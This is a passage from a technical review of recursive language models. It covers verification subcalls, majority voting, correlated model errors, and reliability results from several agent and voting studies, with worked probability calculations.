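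Many of these errors did not show up in final-answer accuracy. On the familiar positions, the single-context model named the right winner in 96.9% of runs, but gave a valid proof as well in only 81.6%. The figures for the recursive model were 99.2% and 96.9%. A benchmark that scores only final answers can therefore miss wrong reports that did not change the answer, even though the same kind of error may lead to a wrong answer on the next question.

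The best results for deep recursion come from a follow-up with small models trained from scratch. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested them on nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. In this example, one subcall doubles 2 and returns 4, the next squares 4 and returns 6, and the final result is 7. The recursive model and a model with one long context were both almost perfect on expressions like those in training. When the written-out calculation was two to two and a half times as long as the training limit, the recursive model still got 98.6% right, while the model with one long context got 10.6%, about the rate of guessing a digit. The recursive model also stayed accurate when the calls were nested more deeply than in training.

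They argue that a model given the whole context learns shortcuts, such as copying a nearby value that happened to equal the answer in training. A subcall given only its own subproblem can't do this, and the subproblem looks the same at any depth. Accuracy fell to 76.4% on calculations more than five times the training limit, where some of the subproblems had also become longer.

A recursive model can stay accurate at depth if its calls are almost never wrong. In a calculation with 30 calls that must all be right, each call must be right 99.97% of the time for the whole calculation to be right 99% of the time. Small models can reach that accuracy on double(2), because the expression contains everything the child needs and has one exact answer. A chunk of a maintenance file often leaves out something the child needs and has no single exact answer.

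## Checking reports with verification subcalls

If a child isn't accurate enough on its own, the root can have another subcall check the child's report before using it. The errors this verification subcall can find depend mostly on what the root puts in its prompt.

### What the checker sees

Four child calls return faulty reports from the pump's file. The first reports that the relief valve opens at 900 bar. The second returns "Pressure test passed", although the technician postponed the test. The third returns "No faults found" for a document whose last paragraph records a leak. The fourth returns "Relief valve reset and working" but omits that the valve now opens at 9 bar.

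A checker that sees only the report can detect that 900 bar is absurd, that the report contradicts itself, or that it doesn't answer the question. But nothing would lead it to flag "Pressure test passed", which is an ordinary entry in a maintenance report.

A checker given both the report and the source chunk can compare them claim by claim, and would probably find the sentence about the postponed test. In 2023, Ought tried this kind of check on summaries of academic papers and called it factored verification. A model splits the summary into claims and checks each one against the source. The method detected an average of 0.84 unsupported claims in each GPT-4 summary, and 0.46 after GPT-4 revised the summaries in response to the criticism. Both averages exclude errors that the checker missed.

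The root can also put the same question to a new child, with the same chunk but without the earlier report. If the two answers conflict, at least one of them is wrong. The earlier report can't sway the new child, which may notice the leak that the other one overlooked. If both children make the same mistake, however, they will agree. (With three or more answers, the root can take a majority vote.)

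Code can test a report's range, sign or format exactly and with very little compute. For example, it can reject a pressure above 50 bar, or a reply with 97 labels for 100 questions. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies a format test to the calls its orchestrator makes. If the program can't read a call, it skips the call and returns an error status, so the orchestrator can correct the format in the next round. Tests like this can find a missing field, but they can't detect a plausible wrong value in the right field.

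| What the checker sees | "900 bar" | "Pressure test passed" | Overlooked leak | Missing 9 bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report alone | Usually caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The report and the chunk | Usually caught | Usually caught | Caught if the checker rereads the whole chunk | Missed |
| The chunk and the question, without the report | Usually caught | Usually caught | Often caught | Missed |
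| The report, tested by code | Caught if the code sets a range | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the format requires a pressure |

### Why omissions get past the checks

The two documents about batch K4 show why the results in the last column are so poor. Maintenance report 31 records that the pump's inlet seal, from batch K4, passed on its second test, and the child that read it returned "No problem found". If the root gives a checker that answer, the maintenance report and the engineer's question, the checker will confirm that the maintenance report describes no problem. A new child will return the same answer, and code has nothing to test.

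To find the danger, a subcall has to reread maintenance report 31 with a better question, such as whether any seal from batch K4 needed a second test. But nothing in either child's report would lead the root to generate that question. If the root already had the question, an ordinary subcall could answer it without a separate checker.

If the root asks the checker more generally what the report leaves out, the checker has to select what might matter, because a 20-word report omits almost everything in a 1,000-word document. The checker has no more information about the other documents than the child had. It might mention the second test, which is a little unusual, but it would be less likely to mention the batch number. The root can get both by telling every child to list all tests, results and batch numbers, but this replaces the short report with a longer one instead of checking it.

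Omissions also take more work to look for. A checker can confirm a claim by reading only the passage that supports it, but it has to reread the whole chunk to confirm that nothing is missing. Checking every report for omissions therefore roughly doubles the reading.

### How much a checker improves the odds

Suppose 5% of reports are wrong, and a checker rejects 80% of the wrong ones but also 5% of the correct ones. Of 10,000 reports, 500 are wrong, and the checker lets 100 of them through. It accepts 9,025 of the 9,500 correct reports. Of the 9,125 accepted reports, 100 are therefore wrong, or 1.1%. In general, if q is the error rate, c the share of wrong reports that the checker catches and r the share of correct reports that it rejects, the share of accepted reports that are wrong is

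q(1 − c) / [q(1 − c) + (1 − q)(1 − r)]

Without checking, if an answer needs 100 correct reports, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. If the root repeats each rejected subcall until the checker accepts a report, the chance rises to about 33%. This takes about 110 ordinary subcalls and 110 checks instead of 100 subcalls. To reach a 90% chance, the checker would have to catch about 98% of the wrong reports.

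The calculation assumes that every repeated subcall has a fresh 95% chance of being right. Suppose instead that the child misreads the same 5% of chunks every time. If the checker's verdicts vary between attempts, it rejects each wrong report four times on average before accepting it, so the final error rate is still 5%. If the checker always gives the same verdict on the same report, the loop never ends for the wrong reports it catches.

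A limit on attempts helps in both cases. The root could stop after three rejections and mark the chunk as unresolved. If the verdicts vary, this would flag 51% of the chunks that the child always misreads, but only one in 8,000 of the others. The root could then print the flagged chunks and read them itself.

The calculation also assumes that the checker is as good at catching the child's errors as it is at catching any others. A checker that uses the same model as the child may misread the same text. For example, a technician's note that a pressure test is "OK to defer" means that nobody did the test, but a model may take it as a pass. If the child makes this mistake and reports "Pressure test OK", the checker may make it too and find that the note supports the report.

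Suppose 2% of chunks contain a passage that child and checker always misread in the same way, and the child makes ordinary errors on 3% of the others. The overall error rate is still about 5%, but with the same checker, the chance that all 100 reports are correct falls from 33% to 7%. Even a checker that caught every ordinary error couldn't raise it above 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. A checker's catch rate therefore depends on which child it checks, and a test on planted errors may overstate that rate.

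Checking gains more per subcall in a search. When the root asked 100 children for the relief valve's opening pressure, about three returned a figure, and each figure had a 32% chance of being right. If the root checks only these figures, and the checker performs as above, a figure that passes has a 70% chance of being right, for about three extra subcalls. The gain would be smaller with near matches. A checker given "6 bar" and maintenance report 52 will find the figure supported unless its prompt also specifies which pump the engineer means. If the child with maintenance report 17 missed the correct figure, 9 bar, its reply is one of about 97 that read "not found", and checking those means repeating almost the whole search.

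### Two runs in which the root checked its answer

In GPT-5's search for the winner of the beauty pageant, only one of the last two subcalls checked the answer, though Zhang and colleagues describe both as checks. Its prompt contained the article but not the earlier answer, so the subcall had to answer the question from scratch. The other subcall only shortened the winner's name.

This check could have exposed a mistake in reading the article. It was less likely to reveal that the article was the wrong one, because it tested only one clue from the user's question, that the festival was the thirteenth. The confirming prompt left out the other clues, such as that all three winners of a competition at the festival came from the same province.

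Qwen3-Coder checked far more and did worse. In the run where it had to list pairs of users, its code built the full list in the first step. The root marked the list as its final answer, but then went on to print the first and last pairs and some statistics. These checks could reveal a formatting error or an implausible total, but not a wrong label.

The root then made new subcalls to label the questions again and rebuilt the list. It did this five times. Relabelling can reveal wrong labels, because two sets of labels differ wherever only one contains a mistake. But this helps only if the root compares the results and uses them. In the end, the root returned none of the lists it built.

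Zhang and colleagues often saw Qwen3-Coder verify its answers over and over. They suspect this happened because the system prompt wasn't written for this model and the model wasn't trained for the role. A root that checks its work needs a rule for when to stop and which answer to return.

### Instructions to verify every answer

The hints that Zhang and colleagues gave the RLM for LongCoT-mini include a rule that the root must not use an answer it hasn't verified. The root can send a reworded subquestion to another child and accept the answer only if both agree, or it can check the answer's range, sign, units and form. If the answer fails, the root repeats the subcall and adds the reason for the failure. With the hints, the RLM's score on the benchmark's interdependent reasoning problems rose from 50.6% to 65.6%.

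The last 15 points may not all come from verification, because the hints changed nearly everything else too. They also require complete prompts and full delegation, and they instruct the root to have a child plan the subquestions, to keep every answer in one dictionary and to assemble the final answer from that dictionary alone. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the same hints without verification, but they did give GPT-5.2 on its own a similar set without the instructions about subcalls.

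| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 alone, with similar hints | RLM | RLM with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 37.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 30.0 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 28.6 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

The hints produced the largest gains in mathematics and computer science, where the RLM without hints had done worse than GPT-5.2 alone. The root had probably tried to solve these problems in its own code. The hints state that this approach scores about 0% and instruct the root to stop if it starts writing a solver, so more delegation could explain much of the gain. In mathematics, GPT-5.2 alone gained 11 points from similar hints without making any subcalls, and its 37.0% is higher than the RLM's 32.0%. Verification can add little in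 logic and chess, where the RLM scored 86.7% and 93.0% without hints.

The hints also include a sample program that breaks their own rule. It works through the subquestions layer by layer and saves each answer in the dictionary of verified answers without checking it. If the root copied this program unchanged, the children in the next layer would receive unchecked answers labeled as verified, with instructions to use them exactly and not recompute them.

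### Checking tools that measure satellite images

*RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on what checking does to errors, though in a different kind of agent. These agents answer questions about satellite and aerial images using tools that detect objects, measure areas or compute averages. A tool's output is much like a child's report, since the agent relies on it without doing the work itself. In 1,229 runs of earlier agents on three benchmarks, 22.7% to 41.3% of the tasks that relied on tool outputs included a wrong output from a tool that had run normally. In 82% to 93% of those tasks, the agent used the wrong output and gave a matching wrong answer.

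RSure-Agent requires each tool to return evidence with its output, such as the outlines of the objects it counted, the number of valid pixels or the settings it used. Code first checks that the tool ran normally, that all the evidence is there, and that the call doesn't repeat an earlier one. A verifier then gets the image, the question, the output, the evidence and a score for how well the tool did on similar past tasks. The verifier runs on the same model as the agent but doesn't see the agent's earlier reasoning. It can accept the output, reject it or request more evidence. The agent writes its final answer using only the accepted outputs.

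In one task, a tool measured the area of small vehicles as 506.6 square meters. The evidence showed that the outline included a swimming pool, so the verifier rejected the output. A second attempt gave 34.2 square meters, which was within the accepted range.

With GPT-5 as the model, at least one output failed the checks in 569 of the 1,229 tasks. In 520 of these, the agent requested more evidence and then obtained an output that the verifier accepted. It answered 246 of those 520 tasks (47.3%) correctly.

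| Benchmark | Error propagation without checking | Error propagation with checking | Correct answers without checking | Correct answers with checking | Correct answers after a failed check and a later accepted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarthBench | 95.5% | 69.6% | 64.9% | 68.1% | 59.4% |
| ThinkGeo | 93.4% | 71.2% | 21.1% | 23.6% | 50.0% |
| TerraLogic | 96.8% | 75.5% | 26.4% | 31.4% | 34.0% |

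The 47.3% doesn't measure the verifier's accuracy, because the agent can still go wrong in its plan or a later step. Most of these tasks are also hard. On ThinkGeo and TerraLogic, the agent did better on tasks where a check failed and a later output was accepted than it did overall, but on EarthBench it did worse.

Error propagation is the share of tasks with a wrong output in which the agent used that output and gave a matching wrong answer. It fell by 21 to 26 percentage points with checking. The drop doesn't compare the same errors with and without checking, because a failed check changes the agent's later tool calls and therefore which tasks contain errors. The share of correct answers rose by only 2.5 to 5 points, which is plausible if most tasks contain no wrong output. For an earlier agent on EarthBench, about 20% of tasks contained one, so preventing 26% of those errors from reaching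 the answer would affect about 5% of tasks.

Even with checking, about 70% to 76% of the tasks with a wrong output ended in a matching wrong answer. One reason may be that the verifier shares the agent's blind spots. The verifier always ran on the agent's own model, so the experiments can't show whether a different model would have caught more errors.

Liu and colleagues also compared three ways of checking on EarthBench. Their adaptation of CRITIC, an older method that checks the agent's finished answer with further tool calls, scored 66.9%. Their adaptation of Tools Fail, in which the model judges each output using the image, the task and a checklist, scored 65.3%. RSure-Agent scored 68.1% and used fewer tokens than either. This suggests that checkers do better when they can see how a report was produced, which an RLM usually can't show them because the child's reasoning is gone. But EarthBench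 has only 248 questions, and RSure-Agent answered just eight more correctly than the agent without checks and three more than CRITIC, so the ranking could easily change in another run.

One failure closely resembles an omission. The question asked for the average surface temperature in the Sahara from June to September 2018, but the input had no images from September. A tool computed the average of the seven available images as 314.0 kelvin. The verifier accepted this value because it was the average of those images. It had compared the output with its source, and September was missing from both. The agent had noticed the gap and tried another method, but that method also needed missing data. It then chose the closest option, 314.6 kelvin, while the correct answer was 312.0.

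### Central checking and the 17-fold error factor

RSure-Agent's verifier judges one output at a time, but a root that reads all the reports can also compare them with each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested what such central checking adds by comparing five ways of organising agents on six benchmarks, using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the independent design, agents work separately and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized design, an orchestrator assigns the work over several rounds and checks the results before combining them. In the decentralized design, agents debate each other. The hybrid design has an orchestrator but also allows some discussion between agents.

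An often-quoted result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized agents only 4.4 times. Independent agents can't have given 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the time. A system that failed every task would have an error rate only 1.9 times as high.

Kim and colleagues define two error factors. The task-level factor is a system's share of failed tasks divided by the single agent's share, and they put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level factor is an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors.

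| Design | Tasks solved | Task-level factor, calculated from the tasks solved | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The task-level factors in the table are a little lower than the published range, perhaps because Kim and colleagues averaged over the benchmarks differently. With either set of task-level factors, central checking helps much less than the trace-level factors suggest. It lowered the failure rate from 1.18 times the single agent's to about the same as the single agent's. In a regression that included other features of the systems, the trace-level factor did not significantly predict success by itself (p = 0.66). The regression is weak evidence, though, because Kim and colleagues used one value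 per design for all benchmarks, which left only five different values.

Central checking did reduce some kinds of error. The rate of logical contradictions was 9.1% in the centralized design and 16.8% in the independent one, and the rate of failures to use a fact established earlier was 8.3% and 24.1%, respectively. Kim and colleagues call these failures "context omission", but they differ from the omissions in an RLM's reports. An orchestrator can bring back a fact that an agent has already established, whereas the root in the pump example never received the second test or the batch number.

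The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of checking. The orchestrator planned the work too, and the centralized design took almost four times as many turns as a single agent. The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate lines of research, the centralized design solved 63.1% and the single agent 34.9%. On a planning task in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the centralized design solved 28.2% and the single agent 56.8%.

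*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) derives a bound on the error rate with a central checker that notices each error with probability d, its detection rate. Suppose n agents work on separate subtasks, each errs independently with probability p, and the result is wrong if any error survives. Without a checker, the result is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np, or n times a single agent's error rate. With a checker, the probability that a given agent errs and the checker misses it is p(1 − d), so the result is wrong at most n(1 − d) times as often as a single agent.

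In Banu's example, three agents write parts of a software change and each makes an error 10% of the time. Without a reviewer, the combined change is wrong 27.1% of the time. A reviewer that catches half the errors almost halves this rate, to 14.3%, as the bound suggests.

The bound is much less informative for long runs. With 100 children, an error rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, it falls fivefold, from 100 to 20, but the probability of a wrong result falls only from 99.4% to 63.4%. The last figure is slightly too low because the formula assumes that the system replaces every detected error with a correct result and never rejects a correct one. With repeated subcalls and false rejections, as in the earlier calculation, the probability is 67%.

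Banu finds the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 consistent with the bound but warns against using them to estimate n or d. But Banu is wrong to describe them as ratios of task-level error rates, so they offer little support for the bound. The detection rate, d, also differs between kinds of error. For an omission like the one from maintenance report 31, d is close to zero, so adding a checker barely changes the bound.

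## Repeating subcalls and voting on the answers

An RLM can also guard against errors by getting several answers to the same subquestion and combining them, usually by majority vote. Voting doesn't require a checker that can recognise mistakes, but it works only if the calls tend to go wrong on different chunks.

### Where a program can repeat work

There are four places where repetition can go.

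- The same subcall. The code sends one chunk and one prompt to three children, whose answers differ only because a model picks its words partly at random.
- Overlapping chunks. If each chunk holds three maintenance reports and the chunks start one report apart, three children read almost every report, each time next to different neighbours.
- Different splits. The code can group the file by date the first time and by component the second time.
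- Whole runs. The program starts again from the user's question, and each root writes its own code.

Repeating a subcall and voting on the answers corrects random errors, but not errors caused by a bad prompt from the root, because every copy receives the same prompt. Repeating the whole run can also correct the root's mistakes, but it helps little when many subcalls must all be right. If a run has 100 subcalls that are each right 95% of the time, all of them are right in only 0.6% of runs, and the chance that at least one of eight runs is correct is still below 5%. Such tasks need a vote on the answers to each leaf subcall.

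### The majority of three

Suppose each call is wrong with probability q and the errors are independent. In the worst case, all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. A majority of three is then wrong when two or three of the calls are wrong, which has probability

3q²(1 − q) + q³

For q = 5%, this is 0.7%. If the final answer needs 100 correct reports, the chance that all 100 are right rises from 0.6% to about 48%.

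The third call can't change the result if the first two agree, so the code can skip it unless they differ, which happens for 9.5% of chunks. This reduces the number of subcalls from 300 to about 210.

A better rule is to keep asking until one answer leads by k votes. Suppose the vote is between the right answer and one wrong answer, and let p = 1 − q. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first contains k more right votes than wrong ones and the second k more wrong votes than right ones, so the first is (p/q)^k times as likely. The right answer therefore wins with probability

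p^k / (p^k + q^k)

The last column of the table below shows the results if only half the errors are independent. The other half are shared, so every call gives the same wrong answer on 2.5% of chunks, perhaps because the technician's wording is misleading.

| Rule | Average subcalls per chunk, independent errors | All 100 right, independent errors | All 100 right, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
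| One call | 1.0 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Majority of three | 2.1 | 48% | 6.5% |
| Lead of two votes | 2.2 | 76% | 7.4% |
| Majority of five | 3.2 | 89% | 7.8% |
| Lead of three votes | 3.3 | 99% | 7.9% |

If errors are independent, repeating each subcall until one answer leads by three votes removes almost all of them and takes little more than three calls per chunk. But no voting rule can bring the error rate below 2.5% when the calls share errors, so the chance that all 100 reports are right is at most 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%. The root also can't detect these shared errors from the votes, because the calls are unanimous on the chunks they all misread.

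Voting can also remove wrong answers from a search. In the search for the relief valve's opening pressure, about three of the 100 children returned a figure, each with a 32% chance of being right. The code can repeat the question twice for each of those chunks, which takes about six extra subcalls. If it keeps a figure only when at least one new call also returns it, the figures it keeps are right at least 92% of the time. But this removes only figures invented at random. A child that reads maintenance report 52 will probably return "6 bar" all three times, because the report gives that pressure.

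### Voting with parts that can fail

These calculations assume that code counts the votes without error. If the answers are free text, a model may have to compare them, and it can make mistakes too. Von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures from 1952, printed in 1956) studied machines in which every part can fail, including the parts that correct errors.

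Von Neumann's design uses gates, which take a few yes-or-no inputs and return one yes-or-no output. It alternates levels that compute with levels in which three-input majority gates combine three copies of each result. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) reports that he showed this works if each gate fails less than 0.73% of the time. He also noticed that majority voting must break down once gates fail one time in six.

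That limit takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose each of a gate's three inputs is wrong with probability a, independently. A perfect majority gate would be wrong with probability 3a² − 2a³, which is the formula for the majority of three again. A noisy gate also flips its output with probability ε, so its output is wrong with probability

m(a) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3a² − 2a³)

A coin toss is wrong half the time, so let d = ½ − a be the input's advantage over a coin toss. Substituting this into the formula gives the output's advantage:

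d′ = (1 − 2ε)(1.5d − 2d³)

When d is small, the d³ term hardly matters, and each level multiplies the advantage by 1.5(1 − 2ε). This factor is above 1 only if ε is below 1/6. At 1/6 or more, the advantage shrinks at every level, whatever its size, and a tall enough tree ends up no better than a coin toss. Below 1/6, the error rate settles at a fixed value as the tree gets taller. That value is 5.9% for gates that fail 5% of the time, 14.6% for gates that fail 10%, and 31% for gates that fail 15%.

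Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, proved that no other kind of three-input gate does better in a tree. They also proved that when the gates' error rate is below one sixth, a tree of such gates can compute any yes-or-no function reliably, in the weak sense that the tree's error rate stays a fixed distance below 50%. Gates with more inputs tolerate more noise. Evans and Schulman derived the exact limit for every odd number of inputs, which is 23.3% for five and 27.1% for seven.

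If code counts the votes, ε is zero and the limit disappears, because 3a² − 2a³ is less than a for any a between zero and one half. This is a good reason to have children return values that code can compare. The limit matters when a model picks the winner at every level of a deep tree, or when people do so in HCH.

Several assumptions behind the theorem fail for model calls.

- Gates fail independently of each other and of their inputs. Calls to one model tend to fail on the same difficult passages.
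- Every gate fails at exactly the rate ε. Hajek and Weller need this for their positive result, and describe such gates as "reliably unreliable". If gates may also fail less often, the best guarantee they cite holds only up to 8.4%.
- Somebody has already designed a circuit that would give the right answer if no gate failed. A root has to invent its own way of splitting the question, and the resulting design may be wrong even if every call does its part.

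The theorem assumes that the circuit can use each original input as often as necessary without error. This assumption does hold for an RLM, because the text stays in its variable.

### Reliability amplification in HCH

Christiano adapted the idea to trees of people or models, where errors build up with every round of delegation. In 2016 he proposed alternating delegation with "reliability amplification", a step that restores reliability.

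He treats an unreliable helper as one who is well-meaning with probability 1 − ε and hostile with probability ε. The procedure draws three helpers, who talk for a while and each propose an action. Each then votes for all the proposals they approve of, and one of the proposals with the most approvals wins. If ε is 1%, two or more of the three are hostile in only 0.03% of draws, and exactly one is hostile in 2.9%. Choosing at random would pick the hostile proposal in a third of the draws with one hostile helper, so the failure rate would stay at about 1%, the same as with a single helper. If the hostile proposal wins only one time in ten, the failure rate falls to about 0.3%.

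In the best case, two well-meaning helpers always outvote a hostile one, and the failure rate ε falls to about 3ε². Whether this offsets the errors added by delegation depends on the initial failure rate. Suppose each round combines ten answers that must all be good and then takes a majority of three. A failure rate of 0.1% rises to 1% when the answers are combined and falls to 0.03% after the vote, so the tree gets more reliable with every round. A rate of 1% grows to 2.6% after one round, 13% after two and 86% after three. The break-even rate is about 0.35%.

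Christiano lists several reasons why voting on answers is harder than ordinary redundant computing. A question may have many good answers. If 99 answers are good and one is bad, and helpers with different good answers can't agree on one of them, voting can't lower the failure rate below 1%. In a long task, the winner of the first vote may have a plan that nobody else knows, so the others can't take over if that helper fails later unless the helpers develop a shared plan first. A hostile helper who is much more capable than the other two could also sway the vote. The helpers also have to spend some of their limited time arguing instead of thinking about the question.

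The scheme also assumes that ε is small for every question. One reader objected that if most helpers fail on a particular question, voting makes failure on it even more likely. This is the shared-error problem, which Christiano treats separately under the name security amplification.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies voting to the smallest possible steps. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and all of them must be right. Earlier models that wrote out the whole solution succeeded with five or six disks and almost always failed beyond that.

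MAKER uses a separate series of calls for each move. Each call receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The program repeats the call until one answer leads by three votes. It also discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both suggest that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, the system completed the puzzle without an error.

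The formula for a lead of k votes shows why a lead of three was enough. If a call is wrong about once in 1,000 attempts, voting until one answer leads by three picks the wrong move about once in a billion decisions, so the risk of any wrong move in a million is about 0.1%. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs only slightly more calls per step.

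Voting works only if each vote covers a very small piece of work. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula implies that a million-step task with a 90% target success rate would cost about twice as much when each call writes out 100 steps before the vote as when it writes one, and more than 10,000 times as much when it writes 1,000. The longer the piece, the less likely any two calls are to produce exactly the same correct answer.

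They also tested for shared errors. In two runs on the same 10,000 random steps, no step was wrong in both. Each run had only about ten errors, so this result makes it unlikely that half the errors were shared, but it can't rule out a smaller share. In the full puzzle, when the program accepted long responses and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding long or badly formatted responses removed much of the excess. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

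A question about a long text is rarely as easy to divide as the puzzle, where each call gets everything it needs and code can compare the answers character by character. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and chose how to divide the task. Labelling a line in OOLONG is fairly similar to the puzzle, but deciding what in a maintenance report matters for a restart is not, because it may depend on another document and two correct answers may have few words in common.

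The MAKER paper acknowledges that its method executes a plan but doesn't find one. In preliminary experiments with a more general version, models proposed and voted on ways to divide up the multiplication of large numbers, and the results were promising. It is still unknown whether many important problems can be divided into such small steps.

### How often calls make the same mistake

Three calls to the same model differ only by chance, so they can make the same mistake. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) analyzed about 75,000 answers from models whose reasoning mode could be switched on or off. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two independently drawn wrong answers more likely to match. The total harm was smaller than this implies, because reasoning also left 2.7 times fewer problems on which a vote could make a difference. Matching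 wrong answers are therefore a bigger concern for a root model whose subcalls use reasoning models than older results on voting suggest.

If a model's most likely answer is wrong, adding votes lowers accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. A majority vote of three is right 35% of the time, and sampling until one answer leads by three votes is right only 23% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, for small models, a vote over 64 samples did worse than a single sample on most of the hard science problems tested. Neither the level of agreement nor the model's token-by-token uncertainty could predict which problems voting would help with.

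Voting still works well on suitable tasks. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an early test in which voting raised one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. But the paper's formula for the gain is too optimistic. If each call has an error rate of q and errors are independent, the formula gives the error rate of m calls as q^m, the chance that all of them are wrong. For three calls with a 5% error rate each, that is about one in 8,000, but a majority can be wrong once in 138 cases.

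Using a different model for each vote seems an obvious remedy. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice results to measure how much this could help.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
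| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Shared errors also affect checking. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked shared mistakes as correct, so it overrated models less accurate than itself.

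The random baseline exaggerates how much of this agreement comes from the models, because people who write multiple-choice tests make some wrong answers more tempting than others. Some answers marked wrong may be correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered wrongly. On one question all 37 chose the same answer, and on six others, 36 did. The paper attributes some of this agreement to flaws in the test.

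More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors could explain this gap, but so could weaker models outvoting the best one. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but this doesn't mean much because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

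These tests measure multiple-choice knowledge, not reading. In an RLM, the answer is usually in the text, which should prevent errors caused by gaps in a model's knowledge. But misleading text can lead different models to the same error, because they all read the same words. If maintenance report 4 gives an outdated setting of 6 bar, five different models would probably all return it.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, so that a call doesn't fail only because of one unlucky phrasing. This may not help much. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites an argument that such variations don't raise the ceiling on majority voting, because the errors remain just as correlated.

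### SRLM: eight runs instead of one

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, applied repetition to whole RLM runs. Their system, SRLM, starts eight runs on the same question and keeps those that ended in the most common answer. It then scores each remaining run by adding the logarithms of the confidences the model stated at each step and multiplying the sum by the number of tokens the model wrote. The run with the score closest to zero is chosen, which favors short runs with high stated confidence. For example, a run of 2,000 tokens with confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% scores about −760, so it is chosen over a run of 5,000 tokens with the same confidences, which scores about −1,900.

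| Task | Model | RLM without subcalls | RLM with subcalls | SRLM without subcalls | SRLM with subcalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | GPT-5 | 65.2 | 59.5 | 74.1 | 68.9 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5 | 89.7 | 86.0 | 94.6 | 92.4 |
| OOLONG | GPT-5 | 50.5 | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.5 |
| CodeQA | Qwen3-Coder | 53.8 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 64.9 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-Coder | 36.3 | 37.1 | 50.1 | 59.7 |
| OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder | 39.1 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 51.8 |

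SRLM did better than a single run in all twelve comparisons. The largest gain, from 37.1 to 59.7, came on BrowseComp-Plus, where most single runs were wrong. Such a gain is possible because wrong runs can return many different names, so a correct answer that appears in three of eight runs may still be the most common.

Both systems take about the same time in this comparison because the eight runs happen in parallel, but SRLM uses roughly eight times as much computation. Using the extra computation for more levels of subcalls can work better. On BrowseComp-Plus, a single run of Qwen3-Coder with two levels of subcalls scored 68.0 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, compared with 59.7 for SRLM.

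It is also unclear how much confidence and length contribute. As Alizadeh and colleagues describe the rule, its second stage only compares runs that have the same answer, so it can change the result only when answers tie for first place. But they report that all three signals together did better than any one alone. Ties may explain this, since eight runs that return eight different names are all tied. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, and found none in which weighting votes by confidence beat a plain majority after correcting for the number of comparisons.

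Alizadeh and colleagues also found that, with GPT-5, subcalls lowered the RLM's score on two of the three tasks, and they conclude that recursion is not the main reason RLMs work. Zhang and colleagues had found gains on all three. The next table shows how many points the first level of subcalls added or subtracted in each paper.

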